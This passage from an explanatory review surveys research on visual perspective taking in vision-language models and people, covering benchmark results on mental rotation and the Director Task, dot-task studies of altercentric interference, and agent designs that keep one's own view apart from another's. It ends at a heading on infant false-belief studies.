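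On Test 1, o3 was right about visibility 75% to 79% of the time whatever the angle. GPT-4o scored between 67% and 78%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 40% when the perspectives were close to 74% when they were nearly opposite, which is odd for a question about lines of sight. As the section on visibility described, o4-mini scored lower at the angles in between.

The differences were much larger on Test 2.

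| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, which symbol | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, which symbol | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini, which symbol | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3, which symbol | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, left or right | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, left or right | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o4-mini, left or right | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
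| o3, left or right | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

A model that reads the symbol as it appears in the picture would show a drop like GPT-4o-mini's, from 82% to 7%, because this method gives the right answer at small angles without any perspective taking and the wrong one at large angles. GPT-4o's left-right answers fit the same explanation. They were right only 19% of the time when the person faced the opposite way, and guessing would have given 50%, so the model was usually reporting left and right as they appear in the picture.

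GPT-4o made a different mistake with symbols. It named 91% of the upright symbols correctly in the control questions, but only 31% in Test 2 when the person's view was nearly the same as its own. It may have been changing symbols when it didn't need to. Prunty and colleagues describe this as an inconsistent attempt to transform the symbol's appearance.

The two reasoning models did best when the perspectives were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and worse in between. Prunty and colleagues think these models relied on swapping left and right and, for symbols, on turning a 6 into a 9, which would fail at intermediate angles.

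Misreading which way the person faces could also lower the scores at intermediate angles. Even when the researchers left out pictures in which the person faced a corner, o3 and o4-mini correctly named the wall in front of the person only about 80% and 77% of the time. But o3's visibility answers also depend on the facing direction, and they were equally accurate at every angle. Misreading that direction therefore can't easily explain why the accuracy of its symbol answers fell from 60% to 33% and then rose to 72%.

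The other possible explanation is that a model might fail to recognize the symbol. A symbol turned towards a person at the side lies sideways in the picture, and the control questions used only upright symbols. Leonard and colleagues found signs of this with GPT-4o, which often answered "E" or "0" at around 90 degrees when they did not limit the possible answers. An M on its side looks like an E, and a sideways 6 or 9 looks somewhat like a 0. This can't be the whole explanation either, because o4-mini's answers also got worse on the left-right questions, which didn't require reading the symbol.

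Test 3 was harder for all four models once the perspectives differed. They were right 75% to 80% of the time at angles below 45 degrees. Above 135 degrees, o3 scored 31% and o4-mini 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got about 2%. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had scored much higher at these angles when they had to give only the symbol or only the side, so they seem to have been unable to mirror the whole scene. These are older models, and Prunty and colleagues tested only models from one company.

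### Knowing that views differ and doing the rotation

A model may fail because it doesn't realize that another observer's view is different, or because it realizes this but can't carry out the rotation. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* separates these causes by asking 24 models three questions about the same pictures of a monkey and a card. The models were right 90% of the time when they only had to recognize that the monkey sees something different. When the question didn't mention the monkey and they had to rotate the characters on the card by 180 degrees, they were right 26% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. When they had to say what the monkey sees, they were right 10% of the time.

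Models that were better at rotating were also better at giving the monkey's view (a correlation of 0.75), while recognizing that the views differ was unrelated to either score. This suggests that rotation is the main obstacle. It is probably not the only one, because some models did worse on the monkey's view than on rotation alone. For example, one version of Qwen scored 100% on recognizing the difference and about 50% on rotation, but 34% on the monkey's view.

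But the answer key for the monkey question is doubtful. The card stands upright with the monkey behind it, so the monkey would see its blank back. If the print showed through, the letter d would look like a b. The key gives p, which is what the monkey would see if the card lay flat between it and the camera. A model that pictured the scene correctly could therefore lose marks. The rotation question doesn't have this problem, and the scores on it were still barely better than guessing.

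### Half turns and quarter turns

Other tests also suggest that models handle half turns better than quarter turns. *SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on 51 kinds of spatial question, from recognizing an object in several pictures to working out how a cluttered table looks from another side. Human participants averaged 91%.

In some questions, the model sees two objects on a table and has to say how they would be arranged if seen from behind or from one side. If the can is nearer than the box from the front, the box is nearer from behind, so reversing the order is enough. From the side, near and far become left and right, as they did for the cup and the ball. The researchers published scores adjusted for guessing. The scores for three of the stronger models and for people, converted back to ordinary percentages, are roughly as follows.

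| | From behind | From the side | From the side, with the front arrangement given in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 58% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 67% | 68% |
| People | 98% | 94% | 94% |

The models could evidently tell how the objects were arranged in the picture, since they did almost perfectly on views from behind. They still did worse on views from the side when the arrangement was stated in words, so most of the remaining errors must have come from the quarter turn itself. These questions were about a viewpoint where nobody was standing, so the models couldn't have misread which way a figure was facing.

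Telling models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Of three smaller models trained for spatial or physical reasoning, Cosmos-Reason1-7B gained the most. When it had only the picture, its score on views from behind rose from about 33% to 65%. Its score on views from the side rose from about 44% to 51%, which is still about chance level. SpaceThinker, another of the three, scored worse on both kinds of view.

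Zhang and colleagues also found a strong preference for the viewer's perspective. They showed models two photographs of a person who had turned their head, and asked which way the person had turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time for the viewer's perspective and 17% for the person's own. GPT-5 was more balanced, at 81% and 78%. Human participants did better with the person's own perspective, at about 80%, than with the viewer's, at about 62%. The wording may therefore have confused them too, even though the researchers stated the intended perspective. Confusion doesn't easily explain Gemini's 17%, because a model unsure whose left and right to use would have scored closer to 50%.

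### Recognizing a place after the camera moves

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to examine a form of spatial memory that suffers in early Alzheimer's disease, and involves no other agent. The observer sees a picture of a landscape with four peaks, then has to pick out the same landscape from four more pictures that share one camera position. The weather, light and colours change between the pictures, so the observer has to rely on how the peaks are arranged. In the original September 2026 comparison, sixteen models and one person answered the same 100 questions, with the camera moved by 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees.

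| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| All 16 models | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognized every landscape when the camera stayed where it was, but only about a third of them when it moved, compared with 25% for guessing. The models' combined score was lowest at 135 degrees and rose again at 180, even though 180 degrees is the larger change. Frey suggests that the models were comparing pictures by some shortcut, such as looking for a mirror image of the original, which partly works at 180 degrees but misleads at 135. Each model answered only 20 questions at each angle, so the combined score is more reliable than those of single models. The human scores come from one participant, so they show that a person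 can do the task, but not how well people do in general.

The wrong landscapes in the main test were very similar to the right one. Even after the best possible rotation, their peaks were on average about 7 metres away from the right one's. When Frey replaced them with landscapes that differed by about 31 metres and changed nothing else, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 39% to 85% on the questions with a moved camera, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 31% to 55%. The models with publicly available weights tested on this version did not improve reliably. Frey concludes that the two stronger models have a coarse map of the landscape.

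A model that had no information about the layout could not have gained so much from this change, so Frey's conclusion is reasonable, but the gain doesn't show that the models rotate the map. The distances between the peaks stay the same from every side, so a model that detected one peak far from the others could rule out a very different landscape without working out the new viewpoint. Such rough comparisons would not be enough if the landscapes were more similar.

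The models' errors are consistent with this. When the human observer was wrong, they chose the most similar of the three wrong landscapes 10 times out of 14. When the models were wrong, they chose each of the three about equally often.

### Supplying the missing step

Frey gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B six different instructions on how to solve the landscapes, but none beat guessing. The best, which told the model to imagine the scene from above and place the camera on that map, reached 24%. Another, which told it to estimate the camera's rotation and mentally turn the peaks, reached 22.5%. The instructions also asked for an explanation in a few sentences, which left little room for careful calculation. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, did no better than the standard version, and both scored 19% once the camera had moved.

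Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained BAGEL, a model that can produce both pictures and text, to draw the view from a new position before answering a question about it. The model is given an image of a room with a red X on the floor. It then has to answer, for example, whether the chair would be on its left or right if it moved to the X and turned left by 90 degrees, or whether an object would be closer or further away. The simulator that generated the rooms also supplied the true view from the X, so the researchers could train the model to reproduce it.

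They compared this with two other kinds of training on about 20,000 simulated examples. One used only the right answers, and the other added a written explanation of how the scene changes. They tested the models on new questions from the same simulator and on rooms from a different one.

| Training | Same simulator | Different simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 62.7% |
| Answers only | 97.5% | 82.0% |
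| Written explanations | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Imagined views | 96.8% | 87.0% |
| Imagined views and answers only, mixed | 97.8% | 87.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on questions with known answers. Drawing the view did not improve the score in the familiar simulator, but raised it by 5 percentage points in the other one. GPT-5, which was not trained for the task, scored 79.8% in the familiar simulator and 69.3% in the other. Training with written explanations gave worse results than training on answers alone. Bigverdi and colleagues suggest this may be because a change of viewpoint is hard to describe in words.

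After training with imagined views, the model scored 96.8% in the familiar simulator whether it produced a picture first or answered directly. The researchers take this as a sign that the training improved the model's internal representation of space. The results were less encouraging on a third set of 66 questions, written by other researchers. Training with imagined views gave 57.6% there, compared with 59.1% for answers alone and 63.6% for the mixture, a range of only four questions. The model may have learned more about its simulated rooms than about changes of viewpoint in general.

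*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) uses linear probes to measure how precisely models already encode an object's rotation, from coarse differences to fine ones. It also introduces RotationCue, which improves the models' answers about rotated objects without changing the picture or directly editing the network's internal activity. Rotation is only part of a change of viewpoint, because the other agent's position also matters.

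Software outside the model can also build the map. Frey describes a 2026 system by Ruan and colleagues that uses separate software to reconstruct a scene and list its landmarks as seen from above. A language model that read only this list performed nearly as well as multimodal models. Given such a map and the other agent's position and facing direction, a program can apply the formula directly, much as the iCub robot's software does.

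## Keeping one's own view separate from the other's

A program with a map of the room can work out exactly which jars Ben sees and still hand him the wrong one. Suppose it stores Ana's view as {small, medium, large} and Ben's as {medium, large}. When Ben asks for "the smallest jar", he means the medium one, but the program will choose the small one if it searches Ana's set instead of his. The program therefore has to use Ben's view when it interprets his request, as well as work out that view correctly.

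An agent therefore has to store both views, label each with its owner, and respond from the right one. If it replaces its own view with Ben's, it loses track of the small jar and can't find it for the next person who asks. If it keeps both views but answers Ben from its own, it makes an egocentric error. The opposite problem is altercentric interference, in which a person judges her own view more slowly or less accurately because somebody else sees something different.

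Setting one's own view aside seems to be a different skill from working out another person's. *Seeing it their way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2010) describes a patient who could work out what was in another person's mind when his own view was less prominent, but not when he held a strong view himself. The paper also cites evidence that setting one's own view aside takes effort. Adults make more egocentric errors when they have to keep something else in mind, and children who can resist their own view tend to do better on general tests of mental control.

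### The dot task

Samson and colleagues designed the dot task to find out whether another person's view also intrudes on one's own. On each trial, the participant saw the word "you", "he" or "she", which indicated whose view to judge, then a digit from 0 to 3, and then a picture of a room. A computer-drawn figure, the avatar, stood in the middle facing the left or right wall, and one or two of the walls had red discs on them. The participant pressed a button to report whether the digit matched the number of discs visible from the view they had to judge.

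In half of the pictures, the participant and the avatar saw the same discs. In the other half, the avatar could not see some of the discs. For example, when two discs were in front of the avatar and one was behind it, the participant saw three and the avatar saw two.

Sixteen students took part in each of the first two experiments. The first mixed judgements about "you" with judgements about the avatar, and the second put the two kinds of judgement in separate blocks. The table gives the average response times for trials where the correct answer was "yes".

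| | Both see the same number | They see different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar's view, mixed trials | 605 ms | 713 ms |
| Own view, mixed trials | 643 ms | 691 ms |
| Avatar's view, separate blocks | 563 ms | 659 ms |
| Own view, separate blocks | 564 ms | 601 ms |

Participants took about 100 milliseconds longer to judge the avatar's view when they saw a different number of discs themselves. Their own view interfered, as it does in egocentric errors. More surprisingly, the avatar also slowed them down when they only had to count the discs they could see. This delay was 48 milliseconds in the first experiment and 37 in the second, where they knew for a whole block that the avatar didn't matter. In the first experiment, errors also rose from 1% to about 7% when the numbers differed, with a similar rise for both kinds of judgement.

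In a third experiment, participants judged only their own view throughout, and they still could not easily ignore what the avatar saw. Samson and colleagues concluded that adults quickly and unintentionally work out what other people can see, which would be a Level 1 ability. Surtees, Samson and Apperly later argued in a 2016 paper that people unintentionally track whether someone sees a thing, but not how it looks to them.

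### Perspective taking or a shift of attention

The delay may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require people to represent what the avatar sees. When the avatar faces left, people tend to look left too. They register the two discs on that wall, and this number interferes with the correct answer, three.

In *Avatars and Arrows* (2014), Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the avatar on half of the trials with an arrow, which can't see but had the same height, area and colours. The 28 participants took an average of 641 milliseconds to report their own view when the numbers matched and 701 when they didn't. The delay was about the same with the arrow as with the avatar.

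Some participants might have carried over a habit from the avatar trials to the arrow trials, so the researchers looked at only the first half of each session, when each participant had seen only avatars or only arrows. The delay was 77 milliseconds for people who started with the avatar and 79 for those who started with the arrow. The delays differed more in the second half. In an analysis that also included some of the trials where the correct answer was no, the delay for arrows fell from 55 milliseconds when they came first to 13 when they came second, while the delay for avatars fell only from 47 to 35.

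The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term "submentalizing" for general processes, such as involuntary shifts of attention, that can stand in for thinking about mental states. She suggests that they let people handle many everyday social situations without considering what anyone else sees or believes, which would make these processes the human equivalent of a behaviour rule.

Samson and colleagues themselves suggested that the avatar's gaze and posture direct attention, and that this helps people work out what it sees. But as *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* points out, the shift of attention could produce the whole delay even if people never work out what the avatar sees. In the original pictures, the avatar directs attention to all the discs whenever the two views match and to only some of them whenever the views differ, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

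One way to separate the two explanations is to have the avatar face discs it cannot see. Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, did this with a fictional cloaking device. If people represent what the avatar sees, blocking its view should remove the delay, but if the avatar only directs their attention, the delay should remain. Researchers have found the delay even when the avatar could not see what the participant saw, which favours the attention explanation.

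Other results favour a social explanation. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Nielsen and colleagues tested a person, an arrow and a two-coloured block. All three interfered with participants' judgements of their own view, but the person interfered most. Only the person's interference was related to how much perspective taking and empathy participants reported in daily life. This is good evidence that something social affects the size of the interference, but weaker evidence that people represent the other's view, because they may follow a person's gaze more readily than they follow a block.

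*Implicit Mentalising during Level-1 Visual Perspective-Taking Indicated by Dissociation with Attention Orienting* defends automatic perspective taking because the effect and the shift of attention can occur separately. *Beyond avatars and arrows* supports neither automatic perspective taking nor the attention explanation. It argues that arrows are a poor control because people use them to point things out to each other. The researchers instead invented an unfamiliar object with a front and varied whether participants thought it was alive. At first the results seemed to favour the attention explanation, but when participants no longer had to switch between their own view and the object's, the interference disappeared, whether or not they thought the object was alive.

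That last result is hard to reconcile with the third experiment by Samson and colleagues, in which participants never switched perspectives and the interference remained. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* also reports no automatic effect in newly sighted children, schoolchildren or adults. The delay in the original task is well established, but it seems to depend on the figure and on what else participants have to do. It is therefore not reliable evidence that people automatically represent what others see.

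### The right temporo-parietal junction

Brain research on keeping the two views apart has focused on the right temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Prunty and colleagues summarize imaging studies that link this area to distinguishing self from other and to holding back one's own view. In these studies, the area is active during Level 2 tasks but not Level 1 tasks.

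Imaging can't show whether the area is necessary for the task or only active during it. Researchers can test this by passing a weak electric current through the scalp to change how easily the brain cells beneath it fire. Martin, Kessler and colleagues used this method and concluded in 2020 that the area has a causal role in "embodied" perspective taking, in which people imagine moving their own body into the other person's position.

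Other stimulation studies point in different directions:

- van Elk, Duizer and colleagues (2016), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction*, asked people to imagine turning their body to match an avatar's position. Stimulation made them slower at this but not at a control task, and only in the first half of the experiment, while the current was on.
- In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Temporoparietal Junction and Inferior Frontal Cortex*, stimulation reduced the extra time that people needed to take another's perspective. Stimulating an area further forward, the inferior frontal cortex, had the same benefit.
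- *Intact embodiment during perspective-taking in older adults* found no effect of more narrowly targeted stimulation in older people.

Both the slower and the faster responses could mean that the area matters, since stimulation may disturb one task and help another. But two of these studies, along with the one by Martin and colleagues, involve imagined movement of the body, which is a way of changing viewpoint. If the area kept the two views apart in general, it should also be active in Level 1 tasks when the views conflict. The imaging results that Prunty and colleagues cite don't show this, so the area may have more to do with changing viewpoint than with keeping the views apart.

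### The Director Task in people

The dot task measures delays of about a tenth of a second or less, whereas in the Director Task a person who fails to keep the views apart picks up the wrong object. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues used the Director Task in 2000 to study how people in conversation take account of what they both know. In the version that Keysar, Lin and Barr used in 2003, the participant and the director stand on opposite sides of a grid of shelves. Some compartments have opaque backs that hide their contents from the director but not from the participant. On the critical trials, an object in one of these compartments fits the director's words better than anything he can see.

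Even adults fail surprisingly often to set aside their own view. In a 2004 experiment by Epley, Morewedge and Keysar, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, adults reached for the hidden object on 24% of critical trials, and children with an average age of six did so on 52%. The original paper's title calls this "equivalent egocentrism but differential correction", meaning that children and adults both start from their own view, but adults more often correct it before they act.

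Zhang and colleagues also give figures from a 2010 study by Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore, expressed as how much more often people are right about what the director sees than about which object he wants. This gap was 72 percentage points for children aged about seven to nine, 67 and 68 points for the two groups in between, 59 points for those aged 14 to 17, and 44 points for adults. If nearly everyone knew what the director could see, the gap would be close to the rate of wrong choices, and adults would have chosen wrongly on more than four in ten critical trials.

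The two studies give very different figures for adults, 24% and about 44%, but they don't contradict each other, because Epley and colleagues counted reaches and used a different procedure. There is therefore no single human error rate to compare a machine with. In both studies, errors become less common with age but are still frequent in people who know that the director can't see through the back of a shelf.

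### Nine models and a hidden block

Zhang and colleagues' August 2026 test separates knowing what the director sees from using that knowledge. In one scene, a small, a medium and a large block stand on a table. A partition hides the large block from the director, who says, "Move the largest block to the right."

1. The model sees the small, medium and large blocks.
2. The director sees only the small and medium blocks.
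3. The largest block the director can see is the medium one, so he must mean that one.
4. A model that relies on its own view picks the large block, which is the egocentric error. A model that picks the small block has made some other mistake.

The researchers used three separate prompts for each scene. In the first, they asked which blocks the director could see, and in the second, which block to move. In the third, they asked both questions in that order, so the model had to write down what the director saw before choosing a block. They used twelve scenes, ran each prompt three times and took the majority answer. The models answered without chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

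The models answered the first prompt correctly 71.3% of the time, but the second only 12.0% of the time. Guessing among three blocks would have given about 33%. The models picked the hidden block 77.8% of the time, so they were not guessing. The table shows how many of the twelve scenes each model got right.

| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Both questions: what he sees | Both questions: which block |
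|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A model might have failed the second prompt because it misjudged the sizes of the blocks or misunderstood "largest". To check this, the researchers removed the partition in one version of the scenes and moved the director to the model's side of the table in another. In both versions, the largest block the model could see was also the largest the director could see. They ran these scenes on seven of the models, leaving out Qwen and Kimi because those two were slow. All seven chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, including the six that had been right in no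 more than one scene in the original test.

This rules out poor vision and poor vocabulary as explanations. It can't show that the models took the director into account in the new scenes, because a model that always picks the largest block it sees would also pass. Together with the original results, this suggests that six of the models were always picking the largest block they saw.

In the version with the director on the model's side, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed the blocks he could see in all 12 scenes when there was no partition, but in only 7 when there was a partition that hid nothing from him. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model assumed a partition blocks the director's view wherever he stands.

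Most of the models did much better when they were first asked what the director could see. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from no correct choices to 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from none to 10. These models could evidently use the director's view once they had written it down, so they had the ability when they failed earlier, but the second prompt alone did not lead them to consider what he saw.

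The two models that hardly improved seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-5.4 listed the visible blocks correctly in 10 scenes when that was the only question, but in only 3 when a second question followed, so its wrong choices may have come partly from wrong lists. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct list in 8 scenes but chose the right block in only 2. In at least 6 scenes, it correctly listed what the director saw but didn't use the list to choose the block.

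Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning corrects the failures of several of the models. Their evidence comes from the prompt with both questions, which prescribes a particular reasoning step, so it doesn't show whether a model reasoning freely would take that step on its own.

Scenes with four blocks tested whether the models were making mistakes because they had too much to keep track of. When the models only had to choose a block, the extra block made almost no difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro was still right every time, and five of the other six were still always wrong. When the models also had to write down the director's view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 10 correct choices to 5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 12. The basic error therefore doesn't seem to depend on how much there is to remember, but the benefit of writing down the director's view can.

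All twelve scenes follow one pattern, but several GPT models also showed the gap between stating a view and using it in the larger test by Guo and colleagues.

### Are the models like children?

Zhang and colleagues write that the models make the egocentric error as children do, rather than as adults do. The nine models had an average gap of 59 points between the two questions, the same as the 14- to 17-year-olds in Dumontheil and colleagues' study, but the comparison has several problems.

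A small gap can result from doing badly on both questions. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 42 points, almost the same as the human adults, but it was right about the director's view in only 5 scenes and chose the right block in none. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Kimi on both questions, yet its gap was 83 points, larger than that of the youngest children. In a 2010 study by Begeer and colleagues, adults with autism had a smaller gap than the comparison group, 34 points against 43. Zhang and colleagues relate this to the use of rules. A person who had learned to ignore everything behind a partition could do well without thinking about what the director sees.

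The average also describes none of the models well. One was always right and seven were always wrong, whereas the six-year-olds in the study by Epley and colleagues were wrong about half the time. By that measure, most of the models did worse than young children, rather than about as well as teenagers. The human gaps are approximate, because the researchers had to reconstruct some of them from accuracy scores on similar tasks.

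According to Epley and colleagues, adults do better than children because they correct their first, egocentric reading more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from never making this correction to always making it when one question came before the other in the same prompt. A child would probably need years to improve that much, so it is more accurate to say that the models make the same error as children than to give them an age.

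### A full grid, in pictures and in text

Prunty and colleagues gave the four OpenAI models from their Rotating Figure Task a Director Task that is closer to the version used with people. It has a grid of 16 compartments filled with everyday objects, and some compartments have opaque backs. The model reads a request such as "select the smallest star" and answers with the object's position, for example C2. The researchers generated 8,000 grids and presented each both as a picture and as text. The text version lists the contents of every compartment and marks the ones the director can't see as blocked, so the model doesn't have to recognize objects or work out lines of sight.

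The table shows the scores for pictures and text combined. It leaves out requests that involved the director's left and right.

| Model | No hidden object fits the request | A hidden object also fits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% |

All four models did much worse when an object hidden from the director also fitted the request. Their average score fell from 74% to 29% with pictures and from 95% to 42% with text. The text version specifies which compartments the director can't see, so most of the errors in that version must come from the models not using this information.

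In these trials, the model only needs to work out which objects the director can see, which is a Level 1 question. Prunty and colleagues count the trials as Level 2 because the model has to hold back its own view. The competition between the two views makes the trials hard, but it can happen at either level.

The models also confused their own left and right with the director's. Some of his requests specified a point of view, such as "the rightmost item from my point of view". When nothing relevant was hidden, the models answered correctly 28% of the time on average if they had to use his left or right, and at least 84% of the time otherwise. When he asked for the rightmost item, their wrong answers were often too far to the right, as would be expected if they were using their own right.

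The exception was o3, which got more than 96% of these requests right. It seems to have reversed left and right when it needed to. Of the individual tasks, it did worst on accounting for hidden objects, and it did worse still when it had to do that and reverse left and right at once.

Unlike the models in the August test, all four could write out their reasoning before answering. The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did much better than the others but still chose wrongly in four or five out of every ten trials with a hidden competitor. Both are older than most of the models in the August test. Gemini 3.0 Pro's perfect score in that test, on much simpler scenes, suggests that the problem is not a permanent limit of such models.

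### Two ways to build the separation in

An engineer can also design an agent so that it keeps the two views in different places. One option is to give the agent a second copy of its own model, with different settings. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, do this using active inference, a theory in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Their agent has one model for itself and another for its partner:

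- M_self = (A, B, C, D)
- M_other = (Aⱼ, Bⱼ, Cⱼ, Dⱼ; θⱼ)

A describes how observations depend on the state of the world, B how actions change that state, C what the agent prefers, and D what it believes at the start. The second model has the same structure, but its contents belong to the partner, *j*. The extra term θⱼ stands for traits the agent can't observe directly, such as how readily the partner cooperates or returns a favour. The agent estimates these from the partner's actions so far.

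The agent then gives each possible action a score:

G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

G_self is the negative of the agent's own expected payoff, and G_other is the negative of its partner's, so the agent prefers actions with a low score. The agent calculates G_self and G_other separately and combines them only in the last step. The designer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the partner's payoff counts relative to the agent's own.

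The researchers tested the agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent is certain that its partner will cooperate, its weighted payoff is 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3 for cooperating and 5(1 − λ) + 0λ for defecting, so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. In simulations where both players had the same λ, they began to cooperate in more than half the rounds at about this value.

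When λ was 0, learning to predict the partner made almost no difference. The agent could model what its partner would do, but the partner's payoff had no influence on its choice. This resembles the gap in the Director Task between stating a view and using it, except that here the gap arises because the agent gives no weight to the partner's payoff.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well the design keeps different views apart, because both players see the full result of every round and so never have different views. The predictions of the partner's moves also come from separate modules, not from running the copied model as if the agent were the partner. In a scene like Ana and Ben's, the copy would help only if the agent gave it Ben's observations. If the agent gave it the agent's own observations, the copy's input would include the small jar, and the agent would make the egocentric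 error despite having two models.

The other option is to keep a single store of facts and label each one with its observer. In *The Observer–Situation Lattice*, Alqithami (2026) stores each belief as a record ⟨φ, e, w⟩, where φ is the fact, e is a pair of an observer and a situation, and w is a weight from 0 to 1 for how credible the fact is. For example, φ could be "the small jar is on the shelf" and e could be (Ana, now).

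The pairs are arranged in an order. One observer ranks above another if she has at least all the information he has, and situations have a similar order, from general to specific. A pair inherits the beliefs of every pair below it:

cred(φ, e) = the largest w in any record ⟨φ, e′, w⟩ with e′ ≤ e

If there is no such record, the credibility is 0. Ana sees everything on the shelves that Ben sees, plus the small jar, so she ranks above him. Suppose the system stores the medium and large jars under Ben and the small jar under Ana, each with a weight of 1. Ana inherits Ben's two jars, so she has all three. The small jar has a credibility of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, because beliefs never pass down the ranking. A search under Ben's label for the smallest jar therefore finds the medium one.

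Inheritance causes trouble when Ben is wrong. Suppose Ana moves the large jar from the left to the right while Ben is out, and he still believes it is on the left. If she ranks above him, she inherits his outdated belief, which contradicts her own. Alqithami's system checks for such contradictions and deletes the less credible belief, so it loses either the record of Ben's mistake or the jar's actual location. The designer can avoid this by arranging the order so that neither inherits from the other, but then Ana no longer gets Ben's correct beliefs automatically.

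Alqithami tested the system on seven classic theory-of-mind problems, and it answered all of them correctly in under a millisecond. For each problem, he chose by hand which beliefs to store under which observer and situation. The tests therefore show that the system can keep different views apart once someone has sorted them, but not that it can work out who saw what. It also needs to look up the right label. If Ben asked for the smallest jar and the system searched under Ana's label, it would still hand him the small jar.

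## Tracking what another agent knows or wrongly believes

To work out what each observer believes without a designer's help, an agent has to watch events as they happen and track who saw each one.

### From seeing to knowing

The observer keeps a separate record for each agent. When an agent sees an event, its record changes to include what it saw. When it doesn't see the event, its record stays as it was. If Kⱼ(t) is agent *j*'s record at time *t*, the rule is:

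- Kⱼ(t) = Kⱼ(t − 1) updated with the event at time *t*, if *j* sees the event
- Kⱼ(t) = Kⱼ(t − 1), if *j* does not see it

Every record starts as "unknown". In the following story, Ana hides a key, and a third person, Cleo, arrives late.

| Event | Who sees it | Ana's record | Ben's record | Cleo's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana puts the key in a drawer | Ana, Ben | drawer | drawer | unknown |
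| 2. Ben leaves, and Ana moves the key to a tin | Ana | tin | drawer | unknown |
| 3. Ben returns with Cleo, and the tin is shut | all three | tin | drawer | unknown |
| 4. Ben opens the drawer and finds it empty | all three | tin | not in the drawer | not in the drawer |

After the third event, neither Ben nor Cleo knows where the key is. Cleo never saw the key, so she is ignorant, and Ana can't predict where she will look first. Ben saw it but missed a later change, so he has a false belief, and Ana can predict that he will try the drawer. When he finds it empty, his false belief turns into ignorance.

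Ana has to judge who can see each event, and a mistake can affect her predictions long afterwards. If she wrongly thinks Ben saw her move the key, she will expect him to go to the tin until something corrects her record of what he knows.

The rule is also a simplification. Ben might hear the tin close, Cleo might tell him about it, or he might forget where the key was. He might also look at something without taking it in. *Six-Year-Olds Use an Intuitive Theory of Attention to Infer What Others See* criticizes earlier research for often equating seeing with knowing, since complex objects take longer to process than simple ones.

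### Children and the false-belief test

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children with a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds were right in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

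Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a shorter version with dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the child answers a belief question about where Sally will look, a reality question about where the marble is, and a memory question about where it was at first. All the children answered the reality and memory questions correctly, so they had followed the story. The belief question was answered correctly by 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children.

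Children who fail usually point to where the object really is, which is an egocentric error. They may not have tracked what Sally saw, or they may have tracked it but been unable to set aside their own knowledge. The test can't distinguish between these causes. It also requires the child to understand a question, so researchers looked for ways to test younger children without asking one.

### What infants expect

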